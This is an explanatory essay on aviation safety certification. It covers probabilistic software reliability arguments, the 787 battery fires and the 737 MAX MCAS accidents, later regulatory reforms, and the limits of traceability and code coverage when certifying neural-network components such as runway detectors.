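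These figures are far too low to show a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but a new type of airliner builds up its flying hours gradually. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) points out that only a few aircraft are in service at first, so the authority initially needs only enough confidence for those aircraft over the next few months. If they fly without a failure, their record supports a prediction for the larger fleet that follows.

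In this invented example, *p* is 90%, the flight tests last 3,000 hours, and each aircraft flies 2,250 hours every six months:

| Six-month period | Average number of aircraft | Clean hours so far | Hours to come | Lowest chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 95.1% |
| Second | 12 | 12,000 | 27,000 | 95.7% |
| Third | 26 | 39,000 | 58,500 | 96.6% |
| Fourth | 40 | 97,500 | 90,000 | 97.5% |

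The guarantee improves even though the fleet is growing, because the record grows faster than the number of hours to be predicted. The chance of getting through all four periods is at least 90%. This is higher than the figure of about 86% obtained by multiplying the four percentages, because each row assumes a different worst case and one program cannot be all of them.

A single dangerous failure caused by the software invalidates the argument, because *p* immediately drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, since it matches what operators of critical systems normally do, which is to take the system out of service, find the fault and either fix it or show that it does not matter. Rushby gives the grounding of the 787 as an example.

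The result assumes that each flight is independent of the others, but *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites work in which small departures from independence made a significant difference. The records also have to be detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. When the log records that the monitor failed but not in which way, even an analysis meant to be cautious can lead to a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

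The most important assumption is the value of *p*. An aircraft has many critical systems, and if 20 of them each had an independent 90% chance of being free of dangerous faults, there would be only a 12% chance that all 20 were free of them. The argument therefore needs a much higher value of *p* for each system, and engineers have to justify that value.

### Whether the credit belongs to experience

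The sociologist John Downer argues that no calculation can establish reliability at this level. Engineers have to judge whether their tests resemble real flights, whether backups are independent and whether they have thought of every hazard. If any of these judgements is wrong, the real probability of failure could easily be higher than one in a billion. Downer accepts that airliners are extraordinarily reliable, but attributes this to stable designs and long service experience. Manufacturers change relatively little from one model to the next, and they learn from the failures of aircraft already flying.

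Engineers concede much of this. In *Assurance of Conventional and Machine Learning Systems*, a NASA presentation, Goodloe cites Downer's work in explaining that the benefit of redundant designs generally cannot be quantified, so manufacturers and authorities must rely partly on judgement. Graydon lists hazards that the industry understood only after something had gone wrong. It learned how dangerous volcanic ash is to jet engines from a British Airways flight in 1982, and that engines react differently to hail and rain from another airliner's flight in 1988.

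Experience with older aircraft does not automatically apply to a new one. Deciding which differences matter takes analysis. Littlewood and Strigini note that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the load to another part that was not designed to carry it. For software, they found no accepted way even to measure how similar two programs are. A new type also has no service record of its own when it carries its first passengers, so other evidence has to justify those flights.

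The 787's unexpected battery failures fit Downer's argument, but its composite airframe supports the other side. The airframe was also new, yet a full-scale test exposed the faulty wing join before the first flight. Analysis seems more trustworthy where engineers can check it against measurements and have a margin for error.

The step-by-step calculation also relies heavily on experience, since every prediction after the first depends on the service record. It differs from Downer's account mainly in its premise that a careful development process can justify substantial confidence before the aircraft enters service.

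### Whether a careful process makes failures rarer

Development assurance is supposed to provide that initial confidence. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini harshly criticized the aviation software standard. As they read it, the authorities required a very low probability of failure, accepted that nobody could demonstrate it, and then approved the software by a different, inadequate method.

They also calculated how little a good track record proves. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects, and there is no other information about it, the chance that it will succeed on the next one is

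(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Eight successes in eight projects would justify 90% confidence that the next project will succeed, but 99% confidence would take 98 successes in 98 projects. Both figures depend on the assumptions that the new project resembles the old ones and that none of the earlier programs has a hidden fault.

Their 2011 retrospective found that the industry had collected disappointingly little evidence in the meantime. For example, nobody was recording how often formally proved properties turned out to be false. People had also drawn opposite conclusions from the impossibility of demonstrating 10⁻⁹. Some opposed using probabilities for design faults and wanted stricter practices instead. Others argued that if nobody could measure the failure rate, the existing standard was right not to require it.

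Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both. They argued that without some estimate of how often approved systems fail, nobody can tell whether stricter practices would be better than the current ones. They also suggested treating careful development as evidence that a program has no dangerous faults at all, which is the *p* in the calculation above.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed two ways to estimate *p*. One was to ask certification staff how many of 100 programs that had met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of a mistake those objectives were meant to catch. The other was to count how many approved programs had been in service without such a failure. They acknowledged weaknesses in both methods, and their paper proposed experiments but reported no results. A *p* of 90% is therefore a plausible assumption, not a measured property of software developed to Level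 A.

The limit on what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows that measuring software reliability is practical in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, so a developer who only meets the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

Another response is to rely less on the software. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote their first paper, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a reactor needed better protection than that, its designers had to add a separate safety system. Airliner designers have fewer ways to manage without the software, because an airliner has to keep flying until it lands, while a reactor can shut down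 and stay shut down.

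## When approved assumptions proved wrong

A safety assessment depends on assumptions about what happens after something fails, and an authority that approves the assessment accepts those assumptions. Tests sometimes expose a mistaken assumption before the aircraft enters service, as happened with the 787's wing join in 2009. Other mistakes come to light only in service, as with the 787's batteries and a flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. In both cases, engineers assumed that a fault would have limited consequences, so they put it in a severity class that required too little protection.

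### A battery that could burn

The 787 has two large lithium-ion batteries of the same model. The main battery, near the front, powers selected equipment on the ground and in flight. The other starts the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small turbine in the tail that generates electricity. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), each battery weighs about 62 pounds (28 kilograms) and has eight cells in an aluminium case. Each cell contains long strips of metal foil wound together with a thin plastic separator between them, all soaked in a flammable liquid.

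If the separator fails, current flows straight from one foil to the other and heats the cell. Above a certain temperature, the cell's chemical reactions produce heat faster than the cell can shed it, which engineers call thermal runaway. The pressure rises until the cell's vent bursts and releases smoke and hot liquid.

The FAA warned in a 2006 issue paper that lithium-ion batteries were much more prone to thermal runaway than older types, especially when overcharged, and that the effects were worse in larger batteries. The special condition that followed had nine requirements, including the ban on self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure. But the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) points out that the FAA had already applied the same nine requirements to the batteries in the Airbus A380's emergency lights, which had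 a different capacity and layout.

### The assumption that one cell would not ignite the rest

Boeing's safety assessment classed a battery that vented with fire as catastrophic, and one that vented smoke without fire as hazardous. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could start a fire, so it required protection that would make overcharging extremely improbable. It expected that an internal short circuit would make one cell vent smoke and that the aircraft's ventilation could handle it.

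This conclusion depended on the other seven cells staying intact. An internal short circuit is a single failure. If it could set the whole battery on fire, the design would break the rule against catastrophic single failures, and Boeing would have to change the design however rare short circuits were. The assumption that the failure would not spread kept the short circuit in the lower severity class.

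The main evidence for this was one test in November 2006. GS Yuasa, the battery's manufacturer, drove a steel nail into a fully charged cell to cause a short circuit. The cell gave off smoke, and its neighbours warmed up but did not vent. The test used a preproduction battery at the typical in-flight temperature of its equipment bay. The battery's case was not electrically grounded, although it would be on the aircraft.

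After the failures in service, investigators repeated the test under other conditions. The NTSB gives these results:

| Who ran the test | Case grounded? | Temperature | Did the failure spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | About 10–15°C | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | No | 30°C | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 30°C | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 70°C | Yes |
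| NTSB and the testing company UL | No | 70°C | Yes |

In these tests, the failure spread whenever the battery was at its maximum operating temperature of 70°C or its case was grounded. The Japan Transport Safety Board concluded that, in the battery it investigated, the first cell very likely swelled, melted the insulation around it and touched a metal bar. Because the case was grounded, a large current could then flow through it, and the resulting electrical arcs heated the other cells.

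A single test could not have shown that the failure would never spread, even if it had reproduced the aircraft's wiring. GS Yuasa ran other tests to qualify the battery, including overcharging it and short-circuiting its terminals, but none drove a cell into thermal runaway.

Two failures had also occurred during development. On 6 November 2006, the same month as the nail test, a development battery caught fire while a supplier was charging it. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging. In July 2009 a cell vented during a test of the electrical system, probably because of an internal short circuit caused by repeated heavy discharging and fast charging. The failure did not spread, but the test was not designed to find out whether a cell failure could spread.

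Boeing's authorised representatives and the FAA's engineers both reviewed Boeing's safety assessment, but they had little chance of noticing the gap because the assessment never explicitly stated the assumption. The NTSB thinks poor traceability probably contributed to the FAA missing the gap. No certification document linked the special condition on thermal runaway to a hazard, a design requirement and a test. Anyone who tried to make that link would have found that no planned test covered the special condition.

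### A forecast of one in ten million

Boeing also predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. It based this estimate on GS Yuasa's record with about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had vented or failed in any other way.

The industrial cells' service record may have been long enough to support the forecast. With eight cells in a battery, and counting one flight hour as one hour of battery use, 14,000 cells would each need about two years of service without venting to support it at 95% confidence. This calculation is valid only if the cells on the aircraft face the same conditions as the industrial cells, and the NTSB found no documented comparison of how the two uses would stress them. Industrial cells, for example, do not go through repeated changes in altitude.

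Two 787 batteries failed in January 2013, when the fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. If the forecast had been right, the expected number of failures in that time was

52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052

If failures happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of two or more is

1 − e^(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 0.0000135

or about 1 in 74,000. If the forecast applied to each battery separately, the aircraft's two batteries would double the expected number, and the chance would be about 1 in 19,000.

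This is the chance of seeing two failures if the forecast was right, which is different from the chance that the forecast was right. Suppose someone had been 99.9% sure of the forecast and had given the remaining 0.1% to a rate of one failure in 26,000 hours, the rate the fleet actually experienced. After two failures, they should have been about 95% sure that the higher rate was correct. The higher rate is chosen with hindsight, but the example shows that a short period of service can overturn a very confident prediction.

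### Two failures in nine days

The first failure was on a Japan Airlines 787 that had flown only 169 hours. On 7 January 2013, after the passengers and crew had left the aircraft at a gate in Boston, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin. A mechanic found flames about three inches long at the front of the APU battery. All eight cells had gone into thermal runaway. Firefighters took about 80 minutes to remove the battery, and one had minor injuries.

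The second failure happened on 16 January, when an All Nippon Airways 787 was climbing through 32,000 feet over Japan. The pilots received a battery warning and noticed an unusual smell. They landed at Takamatsu 20 minutes later and evacuated the aircraft. The main battery was badly damaged but had not caught fire. Four of the 137 people on board suffered minor injuries during the evacuation.

The two Japanese airlines stopped flying their 787s that day. The FAA then issued an emergency airworthiness directive that barred American 787s from flying until their operators had modified the batteries in a way the agency approved. No approved modification existed yet. Other countries did the same, and soon all 50 delivered 787s were grounded. The FAA had last grounded an airliner type in 1979.

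Boeing could not fix the cause of the battery fires because nobody had found it. The fires had destroyed much of the evidence. The NTSB concluded that a short circuit had started in one of two neighbouring cells in the Boston battery, but it could not establish why. At GS Yuasa's factory, the agency found that flattening the windings could wrinkle the foil and that welding released metal particles near open cells. The company's X-ray scans could not reliably detect either defect.

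France's accident investigators, whose comments appear in the same report, objected that nobody had found stray metal in the Boston battery or proved that wrinkles caused short circuits. They also disputed the evidence that the cells' temperature limit was too high. The NTSB had concluded that the cells began to heat themselves at 62°C, 8 degrees below the limit, but the French investigators argued that the laboratory's equipment could not reliably measure such slow heating and that the first valid reading was at 85°C. The Japan Transport Safety Board suggested that cold nights might have contributed, but it did not identify the mechanism either.

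The redesign therefore had to work whatever the cause was. Boeing changed the charger and the manufacturing process to make a cell less likely to fail. It added insulation between the cells to stop a failure from spreading. It put each battery in a sealed stainless steel enclosure with a titanium duct to the outside, so that heat and smoke would leave the aircraft even if every cell failed. According to the NTSB, the special condition had not required this last measure.

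The industry's development guidelines already suggested limiting the harm from a mistaken assumption in this way. After the Boston and Takamatsu incidents, Boeing no longer had to prove that a failure would never spread, because the aircraft could tolerate one that did.

The FAA approved the changes on 19 April 2013, and a new directive made them compulsory a week later, 100 days after the grounding. In January 2014, a cell vented in the main battery of a 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport, and early information indicated that the enclosure had contained the leak. In November 2017, another cell overheated on a United Airlines 787 approaching Paris, and Boeing said it had not endangered the flight. These incidents suggest that the redesign did more to limit the consequences of a failure than to eliminate its cause.

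The Japanese investigators also found that when a cell vented, the switch connecting the battery to the aircraft could open unexpectedly, a fault that the redesign's enclosure did not address. They asked the FAA to reassess the risk of losing all electrical power.

The NTSB named the internal short circuit as the probable cause of the Boston fire. It attributed the incident to Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA's failure to notice this during certification. It recommended that future tests force a cell into thermal runaway in a realistic installation, and that the FAA consult independent experts early when a design uses new technology.

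### The joint review of the whole aircraft

On 11 January 2013, between the two battery failures, the FAA announced a wider review of the 787's critical systems. The Boeing 787–8 Critical Systems Review Team worked from February to July, and the FAA published its findings in March 2014. The team had seven members from Boeing and six from the FAA. They left out the engines, which have their own type certificates, and the battery failures, because accident investigators were already examining those.

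The team started with records of problems in service and in production, including component failures, airlines' reports and parts that did not match their drawings. It ranked these problems by risk and chose a few components to examine closely, such as the starter-generators, spoiler actuators, fuel tank doors and horizontal stabiliser. It visited supplier and assembly sites in the United States and Italy to trace how particular faults arose.

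They also compared the 787's first 16 months of service with those of earlier Boeing aircraft. More than 96% of its scheduled flights had no delay or cancellation for technical reasons, in line with most earlier models. The number of maintenance problems affecting long flights away from airports was similar to or lower than the Boeing 777's at the same stage, even though more 787s were flying. The defect reports that manufacturers must send to the FAA showed the same pattern.

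The comparison supports only part of the team's conclusion that the 787 met its intended level of safety. Delays and routine defects are common enough to count after 16 months, but catastrophic failures should be far too rare to show up, so an aircraft could match the 777 on all these measures and still have a serious flaw. The stronger evidence came from the detailed examinations, in which the team found that redundant systems had kept the aircraft safe when parts failed.

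It also found that new technology was not the main cause of the problems it studied. The review did not cover the batteries, where inexperience with a new technology clearly mattered, so this finding cannot be extended to the whole aircraft.

Many of the problems came from the way requirements passed between companies. Boeing had to apply tens of thousands of requirements to millions of parts. Some requirements never got from Boeing through its main suppliers to their subcontractors. In other cases, nobody had made clear which supplier was responsible. One supplier treated a precaution on an electrical panel as optional and did not follow the industry standard, and the panel's circuit boards short-circuited.

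The Boeing 787–8 Critical Systems Review Team recommended that Boeing make its suppliers' responsibilities clearer and start each stage of development only after the previous one had met set criteria. It also criticised the FAA's policy for not encouraging inspectors to visit important suppliers further down the chain. GS Yuasa, which supplied Thales, was one of these suppliers. The NTSB found that neither Boeing nor the FAA had audited GS Yuasa before the Boston fire. The FAA's system for choosing which suppliers to evaluate had not selected the company because the agency regarded the battery as a redundant system.

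### The 737 MAX and a wrong assumption about pilots

Nobody died because of the 787's batteries, but the 737 MAX, an updated version of Boeing's smaller airliner, crashed twice within five months. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

Both accidents involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), these engines helped push the nose up, so the pilots' controls would have felt lighter than the rules allowed. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

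It worked as follows:

1. The software read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors.
2. If the angle was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, it moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about 10 seconds.
3. The pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on their control columns.
4. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, the software started again.

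On both flights, a faulty sensor reported an angle that was far too high. The software responded correctly to the number it received and repeatedly pushed the nose down. It was deterministic, so anyone who knew its rules could have calculated its response to that input. The stabiliser could move a little under 5 degrees nose-down, so two activations would take it to its limit if the pilots did not reverse the first. Boeing failed to predict how the crew and the aircraft would behave together.

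An earlier version of MCAS had been less dangerous. It worked only at high speed, moved the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees and needed a second signal, from an acceleration sensor. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, let it move the stabiliser further and removed the need for the second signal.

Boeing could rely on one sensor because it had classified an unwanted activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in more extreme manoeuvres, but never catastrophic. The ban on catastrophic single failures therefore did not apply. Boeing based this classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds, correct it with the trim switches and, if necessary, turn off the stabiliser's motor.

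Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator, but only by making the stabiliser move. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that a failed sensor would also set off other warnings. On the accident flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the pilots' instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. The crews had to work out what was wrong while dealing with all of this at once. In an early simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

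There was some evidence that pilots could handle the fault. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the day before it crashed, and that day's crew switched off the stabiliser's motor and completed the flight. But this was weak support for an assumption that had to hold for every crew, because it was a single success and the crew had help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

The pilots also lacked information about MCAS, because Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave it out of the flight crew manual. The FAA staff who set the training requirements did not know how powerful the software had become. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those staff.

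Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, the assumption about pilots and the missing information. They also criticised maintenance, because a repair had left the sensor misaligned by about 21 degrees. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the Ethiopian accident to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. The NTSB and its French counterpart agreed that MCAS played a central part but said the Ethiopian report should have covered the crew's actions more fully.

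An international panel of regulators found that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Information about it was scattered across documents, some of which did not reflect the later changes. A harsher congressional investigation in 2020 blamed mistaken technical assumptions, secrecy at Boeing and inadequate oversight by the FAA.

The corrected software compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once for each high-angle event, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. As with the battery enclosure, the change made safety less dependent on the original assumption. The pilots still have to fly the aircraft after a sensor fails, but the software no longer keeps pushing the nose down.

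### How problems in service reach the regulator

Certification continues to depend on new information after an airliner enters service. Under American rules, the holder of a type certificate must report certain failures, malfunctions and defects to the FAA, and airlines report problems too. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive. When the danger is urgent, it can do so without waiting for public comments.

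A directive can require an inspection, a new part, a software update, a change to the pilots' instructions or a halt to flying. It may be temporary. The emergency order on the 787's batteries lasted until Boeing had a redesign, and the regular power shutdowns protected aircraft from the counter overflow until corrected software was available.

This process is part of the assurance because it limits how long a mistaken prediction can endanger people. It depends on the manufacturer to report what it knows and on the regulator to understand the problem correctly, and both fell short with the 737 MAX.

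In 2017 Boeing discovered that most 737 MAX aircraft lacked a working alert to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing decided that the fault did not affect safety, planned to correct it in a later software update, and did not tell the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

Nine days after that crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to recognise and stop the unwanted stabiliser movement. The aircraft's safety still depended on the pilots' response. The following month, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not change the software. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a correction.

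The Ethiopian crash came 132 days after the first. The pilots switched off the stabiliser's motor as instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. The motor came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the crash. The FAA followed on 13 March and did not let it return to service until November 2020.

The FAA grounded the 787 on the day of its second battery failure, although nobody had died. It let the MAX keep flying for more than four months after a crash that killed everyone on board. One difference was the evidence. Two battery failures in 52,000 hours plainly contradicted Boeing's forecast, while a single crash could seem to result from poor maintenance and an unprepared crew. But the FAA's own estimate of 15 accidents was already far more than the safety rules were meant to allow.

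### Reforms after the crashes

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA information about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the controls without a command from the pilots. It also stops the FAA from delegating approval of critical design features until the agency has checked the assumptions about human behaviour behind them. The second requirement addresses the mistake on the MAX, where Boeing's assumption about the crew had determined how much protection the software received.

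Other provisions bar managers from interfering with the work of employees who represent the FAA inside a company and require the FAA to approve those employees' appointment. The law also required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the company.

A committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the certification process was effective and that delegation was an appropriate part of it. The committee also doubted that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer. The 787 gives some support to that doubt, since it was an entirely new aircraft and its battery was also approved on an untested assumption.

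### How much work Boeing can do for the FAA

The FAA approved Boeing's delegation unit in August 2009, late in the 787's certification. Before that, the FAA had delegated work to individual engineers. Boeing's authorised representatives can approve certain tests and reports, but only the FAA can issue a type certificate.

FAA engineers and Boeing's representatives both reviewed the safety assessment and missed the same faulty assumption, so it is hard to blame the battery failures mainly on delegation. More independence might have helped, but the reviewers also needed to know more about lithium-ion batteries, which is why the NTSB recommended bringing in outside experts.

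Other evidence of pressure on Boeing's representatives is stronger. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. An expert panel set up under the 2020 act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate. In September 2025 the FAA proposed a fine of about $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX even though the representative had found that it did not meet the standards.

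Issuing airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft is a separate power from approving a design. The FAA took over issuing these certificates from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after the 787's production problems with gaps between parts. From late September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took turns issuing certificates for some of these aircraft, alternating each week. In July 2026 the FAA fully restored Boeing's authority to issue them for the 787.

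FAA inspectors were issuing all the 737 MAX's airworthiness certificates themselves in January 2024, but that did not guarantee that every aircraft was sound. That month a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts during production. A final inspection can't easily reveal that bolts are missing behind a cabin wall, so whoever signs the certificate relies on the factory's records. The FAA therefore also has to know whether the factory records and checks its work properly.

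### Air India flight 171

The 787 had its first fatal crash on 12 June 2025. Air India flight 171, a 787-8 bound for London Gatwick, came down shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

According to Hindustan Times' *'No final conclusions in AI 171 crash probe'* (2026), the preliminary report by India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau found that the switches controlling fuel to both engines had moved from "run" to "cutoff" shortly after take-off. OrissaPOST's *Significant progress in AI171 crash probe* (2026) adds that fuel to the second engine was cut off within one second of the first. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not.

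These findings explain why the engines lost thrust but not why the switches moved. In February 2026 the bureau rejected reports that it had finished its investigation and said it had reached no final conclusions. In its interim statement on the first anniversary of the crash, it gave no cause and said specialists were still analysing the aircraft's systems, flight recorder data, engine components and maintenance records. On 18 November the final report had still not been published, though it was expected within weeks. Until investigators establish why the fuel was cut off, the accident cannot show whether any assumption in the 787's certification was wrong.

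## What changes when behaviour is learned from data

After the 737 MAX accidents, engineers could find the rules that had made MCAS push the nose down, and rewrite them. An algorithm sets the behaviour of a learned component by adjusting numbers until the component's outputs fit a collection of examples, so nobody writes the rules that turn an input into an output.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a statement of concerns prepared jointly with EUROCAE, examined whether existing aviation standards suit components whose behaviour is learned from data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that it concluded traditional development assurance is not enough by itself. The reasons are easiest to see in a single task, such as finding a runway in an image from an aircraft's camera.

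### How a network comes to recognise a runway

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a landing system with three stages. In the first, which is the only one that matters here, a neural network draws a box around the runway. The second finds the runway's corners and edges, and the third calculates the aircraft's position from them, which can be done with ordinary geometry.

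A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels reaches the network as about 3.1 million numbers. The network consists of layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs, and the last layer gives the position and size of the box and a confidence score. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and a large network can have millions or billions of them.

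Engineers choose how many layers there are and how they connect, but they do not choose the weights. They collect images in which someone has marked the correct box, and run them through the network. A loss function measures how far the network's boxes are from the correct ones. The training algorithm works out how the loss L would change with each weight, then moves every weight a small step (η) in the direction that reduces it:

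new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

The algorithm repeats this many times. The engineers then freeze the weights and try the network on images they had kept back.

According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), training rarely brings the loss to zero, and even zero loss on the training images would not guarantee accuracy on new ones. Mathematicians can derive statistical limits on the error, but only from assumptions that do not hold in practice.

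### A requirement that nobody can finish writing

The requirement for the spoiler program in the earlier example was short and complete. A tester could use it to determine the right answer for any combination of its three conditions. Goodloe calls this kind of requirement an actionable specification in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. It is precise enough to show what the system should do and therefore what would count as a mistake.

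Engineers can write part of such a specification for a runway detector. Bougacha and colleagues set out an operational design domain in which the aircraft is between 280 and 6,000 metres from the start of the runway and within 3 degrees of its centreline, the weather is good, and the runway has the usual painted stripes at its end. But nobody knows how to write the rest, which would define which arrangements of 3.1 million numbers show a runway. "A long grey strip with white stripes at one end" would exclude a runway with worn paint and might include a stretch of road. Goodloe raises the same problem with birds, asking what a specification of a hummingbird would be, though a developer may have gigabytes of photographs.

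Engineers often turn to machine learning because a full specification is impossible. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that networks can learn from examples instead. Engineers can still require the detector to find, say, 99% of runways, but that only sets how often it must be correct, and the marked images have to define what counts as correct.

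AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), the report of an industry project whose members included Boeing, Airbus, the FAA and NASA, concluded that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, because it may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the component will receive. A training set can also contradict the part of the specification that engineers were able to write. When Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images in an earlier version of the runway collection, only about 64% fell within the operating conditions they had specified.

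Labels can also be wrong. Bougacha and colleagues found that the runway corner coordinates in a public database were typically off by a few metres, enough to make the labels unusable. They had to correct the coordinates separately for each source of images. A reviewer can find such mistakes by checking images one at a time, but cannot work out from 110,000 correct labels what the network should do with a new image.

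### Weights that trace to no requirement

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, checked which DO-178C objectives a network could meet. They treated the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, because its arithmetic is detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. The code can then be traced easily to the network.

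Traceability fails one step higher, between the requirements and the weights. Nobody can say which weights make the detector work at 6,000 metres, or which requirement a particular weight serves. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) contrasts this with a yaw controller, whose parameters engineers derive from physics or from a requirement.

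A developer might treat the weights as data to avoid the problem. DO-178C lets developers keep settings such as configuration tables in separate files, but they must then verify all the behaviour that results from the files' contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider such verification practical for a small table but impossible for a large network.

Developers can record which images, settings and random starting values produced a given network, and may be able to train it again from that record. The record shows where the weights came from but not what any of them does, and individual weights may not have separate functions. AVSI notes that developers can often delete more than 90% of a network with little effect on its results, and compares this to removing dead code. The comparison is loose, because developers can show that dead code never runs, but they know only that deleting the weights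 made little difference on the images they tried.

Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network could still meet all the applicable objectives at Level D, where DO-178C has none for low-level requirements. From Level C upwards, the standard requires traceability, so the missing link is an unavoidable problem.

### Full coverage from a single picture

Structural coverage also loses its value, because the code of a network contains hardly any of its behaviour. The following network is invented and far smaller than any real one. It has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, for how clearly the runway's stripes stand out and how long the strip of pavement looks. A positive score means that there is a runway. The whole program is one calculation:

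score = w₁ × stripes + w₂ × length + b

Two teams train this network on different images and get different weights:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| w₁, w₂, b | 1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Score for a runway with clear stripes (0.9, 0.8) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Code exercised by that one test | 100% | 100% |
| Score for a runway with faded stripes (0.3, 0.9) | 0.2 | −0.6 |

Both networks pass the first test, which runs all the code in each. Network 2 then misses the second runway. Its weights wrongly make a long strip of pavement count against a runway, but coverage is the same for both networks because their code is identical. Coverage analysis is meant to show when tests have left something out, but here it would show nothing missing after the first image, even though a sensible tester would use more.

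Real networks behave the same way. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven runway detectors with the same architecture and settings, changing only the training images. The detector trained only on images from the X-Plane flight simulator did well on other X-Plane images but badly on images from every other source. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage of a network.

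Coverage depends partly on what testers count as a decision. They could count the cut-off in a unit that replaces negative totals with zero. A network with 300 such units would have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units, far more than anyone could test. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes full coverage under criteria such as MC/DC as trivial for networks built from a smooth function called tanh and intractable for networks with the cut-off. Testers therefore can't use full coverage to decide when to stop testing either kind of network.

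*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines two of the coverage measures that researchers have proposed for networks. Neuron coverage requires tests that activate every unit at least once. Sign-sign coverage, which imitates MC/DC, requires tests showing that each unit can independently change the sign of a unit in the next layer. Goodloe considers activating every unit easy but not very meaningful. In the spoiler program, one condition means that the wheels are spinning, so a test that exercises it also exercises part of the requirement. Nobody assigned such meanings to a network's units, so exercising them all does not show which parts of the task the tests have covered.

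### Unwanted behaviour with no code to blame

Traceability and coverage also help engineers find functions nobody asked for. In ordinary airborne software, unintended behaviour comes from something identifiable, such as particular lines of code. *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* (2022), a conference talk, explains that unintended behaviour in a learned component may instead come from the training data, or from new inputs that activate the network in ways training never did.

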